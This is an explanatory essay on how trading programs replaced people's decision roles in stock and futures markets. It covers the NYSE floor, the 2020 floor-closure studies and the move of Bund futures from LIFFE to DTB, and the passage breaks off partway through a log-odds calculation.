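# What algorithmic trading shows about how fast human decision roles vanish and whether they return

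## The decisions people made in markets, and the machines that took them over

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures and other financial instruments by computer programs that decide the price, size, timing or routing of orders. In 1970 people made nearly all of those choices, on exchange floors or at dealing desks. By the 2010s programs made most of them in the big American and European markets. Exchanges, regulators and traders left a detailed record of the change, which is evidence about how fast people lose a decision role once a machine can fill it, and whether they can take it back.

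A decision role is a recurring choice that a named person has the authority and the means to make, such as what price to quote for a share. Delegation means handing that choice to a machine that acts without a person approving each instance. A computer can do a lot of work without being delegated a decision. In the late 1980s an American system called POSIT automatically paired large investors' orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1989), which regulates US stock markets, noted that an employee of the broker then decided whether each trade should go ahead as matched, so that employee still held the decision role.

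Liquidity and the spread are two measures of how well a market works. Liquidity is how easily someone can trade a large amount quickly without moving the price. The spread is the gap between the highest price at which anyone will buy (the bid) and the lowest at which anyone will sell (the offer). If the bid is $20.00 and the offer is $20.10, someone who buys a share and immediately sells it back loses ten cents. A market maker is a trader or firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell. It makes money from the spread and in return supplies liquidity to people who want to trade now.

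### One order in the 1980s

Suppose a pension fund in 1985 wanted 20,000 shares of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). It called its broker and placed either a market order (buy now, at the going price) or a limit order (buy only at a stated price or better, and wait if necessary). The broker's office sent the order to a booth at the edge of the trading floor, and from there it was carried on foot. Keith and Grody's *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* describes each step of the route.

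A floor broker carried a client's order to the post where that stock traded. Other brokers gathered there with the specialist, the market maker assigned to the stock by the exchange. The floor broker decided how much of the order to reveal, whether to bid at once or wait, and whom to deal with. The specialist ran the auction, managed limit orders left by other brokers, helped brokers find a counterparty, and had to buy or sell on the specialist firm's own account when no reasonable counterparty could be found. Specialists acted as dealers in less than 20% of the shares traded, because a buyer and a seller who met directly could share the spread between them. An exchange employee stood close enough to overhear each trade and marked it on a card for the ticker.

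Bargaining in person could get a customer a better price than the one displayed. According to the SEC, as many as 35% of NYSE trades took place between the bid and the offer in some conditions. When a computer filled an order at the displayed quote, the customer lost the chance of a better price.

Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, traded in pits. *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges* (Sarkar and Tozzi, 1998) describes how a broker time-stamped a ticket, a clerk ran it across the floor or signalled it by hand, and a floor trader shouted the order to the pit, a method called open outcry. The reply often came from a "local", an independent trader dealing for his or her own account. Locals decided what price to call and how much risk to carry, relying heavily on watching everybody else. Kevin Grady, who started on the floor of the New York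 Mercantile Exchange in 1984, told Morrison (2015) that he could recognise by voice, from across the pit, who was bidding and who was offering.

Shares traded outside the exchanges had no trading floor. A broker looked up dealers' prices, telephoned a dealer, and haggled if the order was large. On each call, the dealer decided what price to quote and for how many shares.

### The same order in the 2020s

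The fund's trader now usually picks a program. Greenwich (2021), a firm that surveys investors, listed the three most popular execution strategies of 2020 as implementation shortfall, VWAP and "dark only". Implementation shortfall, which made up 20% of algorithmic volume, tries to keep down the difference between the price when the fund decided to buy and the price it ends up paying. Dark-only programs send orders solely to venues that do not display quotes. VWAP stands for volume-weighted average price:

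VWAP = Σ(pᵢ × vᵢ) / Σvᵢ

where pᵢ is the price of each trade in the market and vᵢ the number of shares in it. If 1,000 shares change hands at $20.00 and 3,000 at $20.20, the VWAP is $20.15. A program aiming at that figure cuts the 20,000 shares into small pieces and buys more of them when the market is busy.

The program sets the size, timing, price limit and venue of each piece. The exchange's computer then matches it with a sell order, typically ranking orders by price and, at equal prices, by time of arrival. The seller may well be another program. Hudson River Trading (2010) described itself to the SEC as a firm that develops automated strategies to provide liquidity, the work that specialists and locals did by eye and voice. Nobody approves each trade, and nobody could in the time available. In 1989 the NYSE guaranteed execution within three minutes for many small orders. By 2012 the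 Globex futures system of CME Group, which owns the Chicago futures exchanges, had an average response time below five milliseconds (Labuszewski and Aldinger, 2012, *Twenty Years of CME Globex*).

The fund may want the day's official closing price for some of its shares, since index funds value their holdings at it. In that case the program holds part of the order back for the closing auction, which executes all participating orders at a single price, as the SEC's *Bats BZX* order (2020) explains. That price is usually the one at which the most shares can trade. Say buyers want 500 shares at up to $20.12, another 300 at up to $20.11 and another 400 at up to $20.10, while sellers offer 400 at $20.10 or more, 400 at $20.11 or more and 500 at $20.12 or more. Only 400 shares can trade at $20.10, because few sellers will accept so little, and only 500 at $20.12, because few buyers will pay so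 much. At $20.11, 800 can trade, so everyone who trades gets that price. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) put closing auctions at about 6% of the NYSE's daily volume. The industry association SIFMA (2020) pointed out that people on the New York floor still take part mainly at the opening and the close.

### Electronic and algorithmic trading

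In electronic trading, computers carry and match the orders, but a person may still decide every one of them. In algorithmic trading, a program makes some of those decisions. British law, following EU rules, makes much the same distinction. The Financial Conduct Authority's handbook defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm automatically determines things like an order's timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. The definition excludes systems that only pass orders along to a trading venue.

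*Article 18 Algorithmic trading* defines trading as algorithmic if any single stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order involves an automated decision. A fund manager who picks the stock, the amount and the day, and uses a VWAP program only to split the order into smaller ones, therefore counts as trading algorithmically. So figures for the "automated share" of a market overstate how much judgement people have given up. The CFTC (2019), the US futures regulator, studied 30 futures contracts from 2013 to 2018 and sorted orders by whether a person or a program had placed them. Gizmodo reported that livestock was the only market in which programs accounted for less than 70% of trades, but these figures don't show who decided to trade.

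High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading in which programs send very large numbers of orders, quotes and cancellations, with no person involved in any single one, over equipment built to minimize delays. The FCA's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* entry defines it this way, but US law had no precise definition when the Congressional Research Service published *High-Frequency Trading* in 2014.

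Many of the landmark systems were electronic well before they were algorithmic:

- 8 February 1971: Nasdaq starts operating, on the date that DW's *50 years of Nasdaq* gives. Nasdaq (2021) describes its original form as the world's first electronic quotation system for shares. It put dealers' prices on a screen, and the dealers went on setting them.
- 1977: the Toronto Stock Exchange launches its Computer Assisted Trading System, the first in the world according to TMX's *Historical Timeline*, published by the exchange's owner. This one matched orders as well as displaying them.
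- 27 October 1986: London's "Big Bang" deregulates share dealing and empties the exchange floor. A man who had worked there recalled "a complete hush" that Monday in the BBC's *How the Big Bang changed the City of London for ever* (2016). Trading moved to telephones and computers, as MoneyWeek recounts, with human dealers still quoting the prices.
- 25 June 1992: Globex goes live in Chicago, a date recorded in CME Group's *2017 Product Anniversaries* (2017). The exchange had conceived it in 1987 to cover the hours when its traders were asleep.
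- 20 October 1997: London replaces market makers' quotes with an electronic order book for its top 100 shares, a change that Euromoney called the biggest since 1986.

Throughout the eleven years between the two London dates, people set the prices in London's electronic market, except for small orders.

### Five decisions and when they passed to machines

The work on the floor and at the desks can be divided into five decisions, which machines took over at different times. The dates are approximate and apply to the large stock and futures markets.

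| Decision | Passed to machines | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Routing: where to send an order | 1976 to the 2000s | Handle unusually large or awkward orders |
| Matching: which buyer trades with which seller | 1977 to the mid-2000s | Trade some options by voice; take part in New York's auctions |
| Quoting: what prices to offer | Mostly the 2000s | Price complex trades; set limits for the programs |
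| Choosing a strategy: what to trade, and how | Partly, from the 2000s | Set the aim; design or pick the program |
| Supervising: watching, limiting, stopping | Partly | Intervene, and answer for the result |

The NYSE automated order routing early because it looked harmless. The exchange's more ambitious plans of the early 1970s had all failed. One of them, CENTAUR, would have had floor brokers carrying terminals with batteries strapped to their belts. Keith and Grody describe a head broker who found that someone had altered his order forms to speed up keypunching. He stood in the middle of the floor tearing them up and refused to trade until he got the old ones back. They argue that these systems failed because almost everyone had to join before anyone gained. The Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), which its designers planned in about an afternoon, didn't need such wide participation.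 It sent small orders straight to the specialist's post, on cards that looked much like the usual tickets.

The New York Stock Exchange's DOT system started in March 1976 with orders of 100 shares. Its successor, SuperDOT, was introduced in 1984 and carried 90% of the exchange's volume fifteen years later, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. These orders bypassed floor brokers, so part of the brokers' job disappeared without anyone having to argue for abolishing it. Later, as rival trading venues multiplied, programs took over choosing between them.

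Matching met much more resistance. The Pacific Stock Exchange had run SCOREX, the first automated execution system on a US exchange, since 1969. In 1989, SCOREX gave the specialist 15 seconds to offer a better price. If the specialist did nothing, it executed the order against the specialist at the best quote. The NYSE used automated execution more sparingly. From August 1983, its computer executed DOT orders that had waited three minutes on the floor, except in stocks whose specialists kept their order books on a screen. By 1989, that exception covered a great many stocks. The SEC estimated that year that about 93% of the share volume in NYSE-listed stocks still traded without automated execution. The economist Larry Harris recalled that well into the 1990s, NYSE specialists "still had to basically press the button".

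This is hard to explain by technical limits. Toronto had been matching orders by computer for twelve years, although the stocks on its system made up only about a fifth of its volume. Bill Lupien, who helped to link the Pacific exchange with New York in 1978, said that automatic execution had been possible then and that the NYSE "didn't want to". The floor's own members owned the exchange, as the SEC Historical Society points out. They could argue that NYSE prices carried weight around the world because of how the floor arrived at them, and Keith and Grody thought it reckless to tamper with that process for the sake of efficiency. Mahoney and Rauterberg conclude in *The Regulation of Trading Markets* that electronic order books have since almost entirely replaced floor and telephone trading in US shares. Globex overtook Chicago's pits in 2004. Floor trading has lasted longest in options,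 because traders can combine them in so many ways, and Cboe still runs an options pit in Chicago.

Quoting looked like the safest job in 1998. Sarkar and Tozzi did not expect electronic systems to match floor traders on large and complicated trades "anytime soon". But they also noted that locals made their living by watching the pit and tended to avoid screens, so new firms that were comfortable with computers would probably replace them. That is roughly what happened. The NYSE automated the dissemination of its quotes in 2003, according to the chronology in Brattle (2011), and by 2012 Labuszewski and Aldinger were writing of "cyber locals" that made markets automatically. These programs did not need to read a crowd, because trading had moved to the screen, where any program could use the list of waiting orders.

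Machines have taken over only part of strategy. People at a fund still decide what to own and which program should buy it, and people at trading firms write the programs. They no longer make the many small choices in between, which used to fill a floor broker's day.

People and machines also share supervision. Toronto changed its rules in 1989 so that the trader responsible for a stock could override the computer's opening price when orderly trading required it. That works when there is one price to review and time to think. Orders that execute in milliseconds have to be checked automatically, and US futures rules require clearing firms to use automated screening to check such orders against risk limits, as Markets Media reported. People set the limits and decide when to shut the system down. How much depends on them varies with market conditions. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading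 in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithms had improved liquidity in normal conditions, but that some kinds may make periods of stress worse.

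## What it means for a role to vanish: the New York trading floor

By early 2020 programs did most of the trading on the New York Stock Exchange, but a few hundred people still went to work on its floor. Whether their decision roles had vanished depends on what one counts:

- Headcount: how many people do the job.
- Share of volume: how much of the market's trading passes through them.
- Discretion: what they may still decide, as distinct from what they merely carry out.
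- Contribution: what gets worse when they are gone.

A role's headcount, share and discretion can be observed while people are still doing it. Measuring its contribution requires removing those people and leaving the rest of the market unchanged, which exchanges don't normally do. The NYSE had to do this on 23 March 2020, when the pandemic closed its floor and trading continued electronically.

### Floor brokers: few people, a third of the closing auction

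Most floor brokers are gone. According to the Congressional Research Service, there were about 2,000 a few decades ago and a few hundred just before the pandemic. When the floor partially reopened in May 2020, about 80 brokers came back, a quarter of the total according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020). That implies there were about 320 before the closure, 84% fewer than the earlier 2,000.

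Their share of volume depends on what is counted. The Congressional Research Service reported that about 80% of trading on the NYSE was electronic just before the closure, which leaves a fifth for people. SIFMA's *NYSE Goes All Electronic* (2020) put floor brokers at about 5% of trading during the day and 33% of the opening and closing auctions. Since the closing auction is only about 7% of volume in NYSE-listed stocks, floor brokers handled roughly 7% of the whole day's trading. The Congressional Research Service's fifth must therefore include something besides brokers, perhaps the trades of the market makers on the floor, or use a broader definition of non-electronic trading.

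SIFMA also estimated that people are involved in 1–2% of all US share trading. Only the NYSE and its small sister exchange, NYSE American, let people on a floor take part in share trading, and together they had 13.1% of the market in early 2020. SIFMA used the closing auction as a proxy for the share of that volume that people handle. The auction's 223 million shares were 2.0% of the 11 billion traded on an average day. The estimate could be too high because programs supply many of the auction's orders, or too low because brokers also trade at other times.

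Although brokers had become scarce, they still entered 35% of closing-auction orders by hand, Hu and Murphy (2020) reported in *Vestigial Tails?*. Since August 2019 these orders have travelled electronically, but a broker still handles them. In Hu and Murphy's sample, which covers the large companies in the S&P 500 index, closing auctions grew from about 4% of trading in 2011 to almost 11% in 2018.

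Most of what floor brokers still decide concerns one type of order, the D Order (discretionary order). A broker can enter, change or cancel a D Order until ten seconds before the 4:00 pm close. Everyone else has to send ordinary orders for the closing auction by 3:50 and can't change them afterwards. After 3:50, the exchange accepts only orders that reduce an imbalance between buyers and sellers. Brokers also get updates every fifteen seconds from 2:00 pm on the orders waiting for the auction, while the public feed starts much later and leaves out D Orders until 3:55.

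Suppose a fund wants to sell 50,000 shares at the close, but only if enough buyers turn up. Its broker can hold the order back, see at 3:58 that buyers outnumber sellers, and submit it. If the price then falls sharply, the broker can still withdraw the order. The broker therefore has some control over timing and price, though much less than a floor broker had in 1985, when brokers also chose whom to deal with and how much of the order to reveal to the crowd.

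The exchange's rules account for some of this remaining business. A client who wants to change an order at 3:58 has to go through a broker because the NYSE accepts late changes only from brokers. Nasdaq runs its closing auction without floor brokers, and no technical obstacle prevents an exchange from offering late changes to everyone. D Orders can cost more than twice as much in fees as ordinary closing orders, so their popularity is good evidence that clients value flexibility, but weaker evidence that they value a broker's judgement. The exchange also has a financial reason to keep the arrangement, since Hu and Murphy estimated that D Orders brought it between $52 million and $101 million in fees in 2018.

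Floor brokers' headcount and their share of trading diverged even further when the floor reopened. On 26 May, with a quarter of the brokers present, D Orders made up 19.1% of the closing auction, against 32.9% in January. Ten days later, NYSE (2020) reported that D Orders were nearly back to their earlier share. On 29 May, when index funds had to adjust their holdings to changes in the MSCI indexes, the closing auction was the seventh largest ever, at 1.55 billion shares. Floor brokers executed more than 780 million shares in it, about a quarter of the volume when both the buying and selling sides of each trade are counted. So three-quarters of the brokers could stay at home for a while without much loss of business, and headcount alone would have overstated how much the role shrank that spring.

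### Specialists: a new title and an older change in the work

Specialists, the floor's market makers, had worked there since 1872, and each handled five to ten stocks. On 12 June 2008 the exchange asked the SEC for permission to phase them out and replace them with designated market makers (DMMs). The SEC agreed on 24 October, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2008). In an announcement carried by Mondo Visione, the exchange said it would begin the change the following week and finish in November. Judged by job title, the 136-year-old role disappeared in about five weeks.

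Specialists' work had begun to change before designated market makers (DMMs) existed. The exchange's Hybrid Market plan, which the SEC set out in five phases, introduced algorithms for specialists in phase two. Under the rules the SEC described at the time, those algorithms could send quotes and trades. A specialist could open a stock in the morning with either a manual transaction or an automated quote.

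DMMs no longer have that choice for ordinary quoting. Hu and Murphy point out that exchange rules require them to use algorithms to maintain their quotes throughout the trading day. The great majority of DMM activity is electronic trading for their own account. The firm assigned to a stock is still responsible for keeping trading in it orderly. It once had to keep a person at the post to do this, but now it mainly runs a program.

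DMMs' floor staff still do a smaller part of the specialist's job. Programs carry out most of each opening and closing auction, and staff deal by hand with any remaining imbalance. They also step in when trading becomes unstable and handle the first trade in newly listed companies. The title is therefore a poor guide to the role, since programs had started quoting while "specialist" was still the official name, and people kept making decisions in the auctions after the name was dropped.

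### Taking the people away

The NYSE closed its floor in 2020 after two people there tested positive for the coronavirus. It was the first time the floor had shut while the electronic market stayed open. Earlier closures, such as those after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during Hurricane Sandy, had stopped all trading on the exchange.

D Orders disappeared when the floor closed, because only floor brokers could use them. DMM staff could no longer run auctions by hand. Information about imbalances at the close now came out at 3:50 pm, whereas floor brokers had been passing it on from 2:00. The DMMs' algorithms kept running from elsewhere, and the DMMs still had their obligations to the market. The closure is therefore a test of what people on the floor contribute, not of what market-making firms as such contribute.

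McCrank (2020), in *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, reported for Reuters that none of the exchange operators had a major technical failure, despite record volumes. SIFMA understood that more orders than usual went unfilled in the NYSE's closing auction. The NYSE group's share of all US share trading fell from 24.4% in March to 22.1% in April, but trading was moving away from exchanges in general, so the floor's closure can't explain the whole decline.

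Simply comparing prices before and after the closure has the same weakness on a larger scale, because almost any market would have looked worse after February, whether or not it had a trading floor. The average spread in US shares rose from 4.7 to 7.2 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) between January and June 2020.

Economists deal with this by comparing changes, a method known as difference-in-differences:

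effect = (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)

Suppose the average spread on NYSE stocks rises from 10 to 16 basis points when the floor closes, while the spread on similar Nasdaq stocks rises from 9 to 13. Nasdaq had no trading floor to close, so its 4-point increase is used to estimate the pandemic's effect. Subtracting that from the NYSE's 6-point increase leaves 2 points as the estimated effect of closing the floor.

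The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel had the floor stayed open, which is a strong assumption for March 2020. The Congressional Research Service observed that share prices had a historic fall in the weeks before the closure and rebounded in the weeks after it. Hu and Murphy suggested that supply chain disruptions may have affected many NYSE-listed companies more than Nasdaq's technology companies. All the results below depend partly on how well each study accounts for these conditions.

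### Evidence that the market got worse

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (*Journal of Finance*), found that floor traders were important to market quality. They applied difference-in-differences to trade and quote records, comparing NYSE-listed stocks with matched Nasdaq-listed stocks. Each NYSE stock was matched with one that resembled it before the floor closed, which helps account for differences between companies but can't guarantee that the pandemic affected both alike.

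After the floor closed, spreads on the NYSE stocks widened relative to those on the Nasdaq stocks. The 2020 working paper, which Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* quotes at length, used the effective spread, which is based on what traders actually paid. If the bid is $20.00 and the offer is $20.10, the midpoint is $20.05. A buyer who pays $20.08 has paid three cents more than the midpoint, and the effective spread is twice that, or six cents. The effective spread is a better test of a trading floor than the quoted spread because people on a floor can bargain for prices between the quotes.

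Pricing errors also grew, by 2–6% according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch teaches. A pricing error is a temporary gap between the price of a trade and an estimate of what the share is worth. If these errors normally averaged 10 basis points, the increase would raise them to 10.2–10.6 basis points. An investor with a few hundred shares wouldn't notice the difference. It adds up across billions of shares a day, but is still small compared with the pandemic's effect on markets that spring.

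A few hundred people on the floor still affected a market where programs send most of the orders. In the working paper, Brogaard and colleagues split the day into half-hours and found the largest effects around the opening and closing auctions. They argued that supplying liquidity is least routine at those times, and that the less routine parts of a job are the hardest to automate.

For the published paper they used the way the floor came back, which happened in two steps:

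- 26 May 2020: about 80 floor brokers returned. They could use D Orders and deal with one another in person again. The DMMs stayed away, and the auctions continued to run electronically.
- 17 June 2020: DMM firms could bring back a limited number of staff to run auctions by hand in some of their stocks. NYSE (2020) did not allow them to accept spoken bids and offers.

The two steps restored different parts of the floor, so their effects can help show where its value came from. If it came from DMM staff setting auction prices by hand, the market should have improved mainly in June, whereas an improvement starting in May would point to the brokers. Brogaard and colleagues concluded from the two reopenings that people who deal with each other in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

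Roesch gave the University at Buffalo another reason, which is that clients get a better result when they allow a broker some latitude in carrying out an order. A broker could exercise that latitude from home if the exchange permitted it, but overhearing information requires a trading floor. It is hard to say how much brokers could overhear in May, when they wore masks and worked between plexiglass barriers. If conversation is what matters, the reopened floor may have offered less of it than the old one.

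The exchanges also published evidence, each favouring its own way of doing business. During the closure, NYSE released a study under the heading "New Data Confirms Stocks Trade Better on the NYSE". Among companies worth more than $500 million, it found that average spreads on NYSE stocks had widened after the floor closed, and that less money was available at the best quotes in the last half-hour of the day. That agrees with Brogaard and colleagues, but NYSE's study deserves less weight than theirs because the exchange earns fees from floor brokers' orders and advertises the floor to companies choosing where to list.

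Nasdaq's chief economist reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* (Mackintosh, 2020), which compared S&P 500 companies on the two exchanges in March 2020 and found lower spreads on Nasdaq both before and after the closure. The choice of stocks explains part of the disagreement. Mackintosh gave more weight to heavily traded companies, and the NYSE complained that five of them, including Apple and Amazon, made up more than 40% of the Nasdaq side of such a comparison.

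In Mackintosh's figures, Nasdaq spreads around the close were 13% lower than the NYSE's with the floor open and 25% lower with it shut. The share of time for which the NYSE offered the best price in its own stocks fell from 36% to 28%. Both changes count in favour of the floor, although Mackintosh was arguing against it. Around the open, however, Nasdaq's advantage shrank from 48% to 38%. Only a week or so of March remained after the closure, which is too little data for a firm conclusion.

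DMM staff worked away from the floor again from 28 December 2020 to 22 January 2021, which gives a little more evidence about them in particular. When a share's price moves too far too fast, US exchanges pause trading in the share for five minutes and then restart it with an auction. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) reported that prices in these auctions were closer to the prices of subsequent trades once the staff had returned. One would expect a person to be useful here, since each case is unusual and there are minutes to think. But the comparison had no control group, and the return coincided with a jump in volume and volatility.

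### Evidence that the closing auction got better

Hu and Murphy looked only at the last minutes of the day and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Before the closing auction, each exchange publishes the likely price, the number of shares that would trade, and how many orders would be left over if the auction were held at that moment. Traders use these figures to decide whether to take part.

The figures the NYSE published before its closing auction were much less accurate than Nasdaq's. From 2011 to 2018, just before 3:55 pm, the published volume was 58% of what eventually traded, against 98% on Nasdaq. The indicated price was more than 105 basis points away from the final price, against about 10 on Nasdaq. At 3:55, when D Orders entered the feed, all the figures jumped. In about one auction in six, an apparent surplus of buyers turned into a surplus of sellers, or the reverse.

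When the floor closed, these forecasts improved. At 3:55 the matched volume on display rose from 56% to 84% of the final total, and it went back down when the brokers returned. Hu and Murphy used Nasdaq stocks as the control group here too. Their estimates of the change on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq were:

| Measure | When the floor closed | When it reopened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of final volume already matched at 3:55 | up 28 percentage points | down 29 points |
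| Gap between the price indicated at 3:55 and the final price | down 124 basis points | up 104 |
| Leftover orders at 3:55, relative to matched ones | down 6 percentage points | up 17 points |
| Gap between the last price before the auction and the closing price | up 4.0 basis points | down 1.9 |

The change in the forecasts reversed when the floor reopened in May, while the pandemic was still going on, so it is hard to blame the pandemic for it. But the rise from 56% to 84% follows largely from the rules. With no brokers to accept late orders, clients had to send ordinary ones by 3:50, and the share of the auction made up of ordinary orders to trade at any price rose from 52.3% in January to between 70% and 75%. More of the final volume was therefore on display at 3:55. Other traders benefited from the better information, but the figure doesn't show that the closing price was more accurate.

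The last row of the table shows an unfavourable change in the closing price. During the closure, the auction pushed prices further from where they had just been trading. Hu and Murphy did not accept this as proof of a worse auction, because a price can also jump for a good reason, so they checked whether the moves reversed the next morning. If an auction lifts a share from $20.00 to $20.10 and it opens the next day at $20.03, most of the rise came from a temporary rush of orders. In their 2011–2018 data, the next opening undid about two-thirds of such moves on the NYSE and about a quarter on Nasdaq. In the 2020 closure, the change in these reversals was too small to distinguish from chance.

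In their October 2021 revision, Hu and Murphy no longer led with the accuracy of the forecasts and relied on price reversals instead, as they do in the published version, *Vestigial Tails?*. There they argue that closing prices are more likely to reverse on the NYSE because brokers can create large imbalances at the last minute, especially in stocks where high fees for broker orders may discourage others from competing. They also count the closure as support for a causal interpretation, which is a stronger claim than the 2020 results on reversals would have allowed. The published argument is the one to weigh against Brogaard and colleagues because it concerns the price that funds pay. The jump in matched volume, which the Congressional Research Service reported to Congress in July 2020, is mostly about how early orders arrive.

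### Whether both can be right

The easiest way to reconcile the two studies is to say that they measure different hours. Brokers might help during the day but do harm in the closing auction. Hu and Murphy took roughly this view in 2020, citing Brogaard and colleagues as a sign that floor trading had some value during the day.

That explanation covers only part of the disagreement, because at the close the two teams are looking at the same event and still disagree about it. In their working paper, Brogaard and colleagues found that the floor's benefits were strongest around the opening and closing auctions. Blonien and Ober (2025), in *Is 24/7 Trading Better?*, summarise the later paper similarly, placing most of the brokers' benefits at the open, at the close and early in the day. Roesch also told the University at Buffalo that auction quality had suffered.

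They may disagree less about the facts than about how to interpret them. In Hu and Murphy's own 2020 estimates, closing prices jumped further without the floor, as one would expect if Brogaard and colleagues are right. The dispute is over whether the larger jumps were mistakes. Hu and Murphy suggested that they might reflect greater uncertainty about NYSE-listed companies. If so, the same uncertainty could also have widened the spreads that Brogaard and colleagues attribute to the missing brokers, unless their matching accounted for it.

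Jegadeesh and Wu (2022), in *Closing auctions*, found that the NYSE's closing auction offers more depth than Nasdaq's, meaning that a large order moves the price less. That fits with the popularity of D Orders, since investors are more willing to bring large orders if they can back out late. A fund with a big position to sell may do better with the NYSE's brokers, while a small investor who has to commit by 3:50 with incomplete information does worse, a difference that an average over all investors would hide.

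Hu and Murphy mentioned another possibility in a footnote to the 2020 version. DMM firms must post narrow spreads all day, which is costly. Some also have floor trading operations, and the brokers' privileges at the close may help pay for that obligation. If so, people trading in the closing auction have been subsidising people who trade earlier in the day. Shutting the floor would have ended the subsidy, so the auction should have improved while daytime spreads widened, and both studies could be right about what they measured.

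Nobody has tested this directly. The fall in the time that the NYSE offered the best price is consistent with it, but equally consistent with programs missing information from the floor. There are also reasons to doubt it. Hu and Murphy describe broking and market making on the floor as distinct businesses, and the extra fees for D Orders go to the exchange. The DMMs' obligations also continued during the closure, which everyone expected to be temporary, so a firm had little reason to rethink its business over two months.

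If programs were missing what people learn from each other on the floor, the brokers contribute something that a machine did not replace. If the subsidy explains the result, much of the benefit comes from a rule that the exchange could rewrite to pay market makers in some other way. Hu and Murphy proposed keeping D Orders but including them in the public feed from the start, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Brokers would still talk to each other on the floor and change orders until the last seconds, but they would lose part of their informational advantage. If daytime spreads then widened, the subsidy would be the more likely explanation.

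## How fast the roles went

The floor of the New York Stock Exchange lost its business over about thirty years. London's busiest futures pit lost most of its own between Christmas 1997 and the following summer. Much of the difference depends on where one starts counting. Both exchanges had known for years that a computer could match orders, and for most of that time the people on their floors carried on as before. It helps to run three clocks:

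- The wait: from the first working electronic system until one seriously competes with the floor.
- The switch: from then until electronic trading has more than half of the business.
- The wind-down: from then until the floor closes.

Competition counts as serious here once traders in the floor's home market can trade the same product or a close copy on a screen during normal hours. The wait for every market starts in 1977, when Toronto launched its matching system. The waits below lasted between 19 and 29 years. Most switches took months or a couple of years, and the longest took seven years. Wind-downs ranged from a few weeks in London to eleven years in Chicago.

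Electronic trading grew slowly during the wait. Sarkar and Tozzi reported that electronic systems handled 7% of the world's futures volume in 1989 and 18% in 1996.

### The Bund moves from London to Frankfurt

In 1988 the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) launched a futures contract on the Bund, a ten-year German government bond. Within a year or so the contract was the exchange's biggest product. Traders bought and sold it by open outcry. In January 1990 seventeen German banks opened an all-electronic exchange in Frankfurt, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB, which became Eurex in 1998). On 23 November that year, the DTB launched its own Bund contract on essentially the same terms.

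Cantillon and Yin (2010), in *Competition between Exchanges*, reconstructed the contest between DTB and LIFFE from both exchanges' archives. DTB attracted so little trading at first that the leading banks behind it agreed in July 1991 to act as market makers for its Bund contract. Its share of Bund trading rose to almost 20%, and in November the banks committed to specific volumes. By 1993 the share was 24%, according to Pirrong (2005), in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*. It then stayed at around 30% for years. Daniel Hodson, who had been LIFFE's chief executive when Bund trading moved to DTB, attributed this to DTB's screens being available only in Germany, in *The Impact of New Technology on the Markets* (1999).

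The restriction was legal. A firm needed an office in Germany to join DTB until its own country's regulators recognised the exchange. France and the Netherlands did so in September 1994, and an EU directive extended access to the rest of the Union in January 1996. DTB offered access from London that March. American regulators also let it place terminals in the United States, and by October 1997 ten firms there produced 18% of its Bund volume. Shirreff reported in *Exchanges* that officials on both sides admitted nobody had expected those terminals to do so well.

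Access may not have been what mattered. Hodson thought DTB won because it could put a terminal anywhere. Cantillon and Yin, who modelled why firms joined each exchange, found that opening up access had only a marginal effect on membership. They also found that DTB would have won a few years sooner if firms had been limited to one exchange. Hodson's view may be compatible with these findings, because a firm that was already a member could send DTB much more business once its London desk had a screen, and a count of members would not show that increase.

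In July 1997, the elected members of LIFFE's board split 10–10 on whether to put most of the exchange's resources into electronic trading. Hodson and two outside directors carried the motion, 13–10. In public, LIFFE continued to call open outcry "the fairest and most efficient" system and said it expected it to remain dominant for the foreseeable future, according to The Independent's *The end of Liffe as we know it*.

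DTB stopped charging trading fees on the Bund in September 1997, and LIFFE matched it within three weeks. On 1 January 1998 DTB abolished admission and annual fees for full members and capped what any user would pay for trading, so large traders who had reached the cap paid nothing for extra contracts. LIFFE did not respond until 27 March. DTB's share of Bund trading rose by 17 percentage points in January, which took it past half. By July it had more than 95%, and by October more than 99.9%.

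Callaway (1998), in *Futures traders silenced by German rival*, reported that traders in LIFFE's Bund pit observed a minute's silence on 5 June as the June contract expired. Four days later LIFFE's members voted by 98% to adopt electronic trading, eleven months after the board had barely managed a majority for it. LIFFE's remaining Bund trading took place on screens from August. The wait had lasted 19 years, the switch 22 months and the wind-down about seven months.

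### Measuring the speed with log-odds

*Liffe still losing ground to rival* (Verity, 1998) reports that LIFFE's share of Bund futures was 70% in the summer of 1997, around 30% in March 1998 and 19% in April. The share fell by about five percentage points a month, and then by eleven in the last month. But percentage points are a poor measure of speed near the ends of the scale. An exchange with 4% of a market, for example, cannot lose another eleven points, however fast its customers are leaving.

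Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds compare what an exchange has with what it lacks, so a share of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(share / (1 − share))

A share of 50% has log-odds of zero, while larger shares have positive log-odds and smaller shares negative ones. A fall of one unit takes a share from 50% to 27%, and another takes it from 27% to 12%. When the log-odds fall by the same amount every month, the odds shrink by a constant proportion. New technologies often replace old ones in roughly this way, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. Log-odds therefore make it possible to compare markets at different stages.

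For LIFFE the calculation goes as follows:

- Summer 1997: ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85
- March 1998: ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85
- April 1998: ln(0.19/0.81) = −1.45

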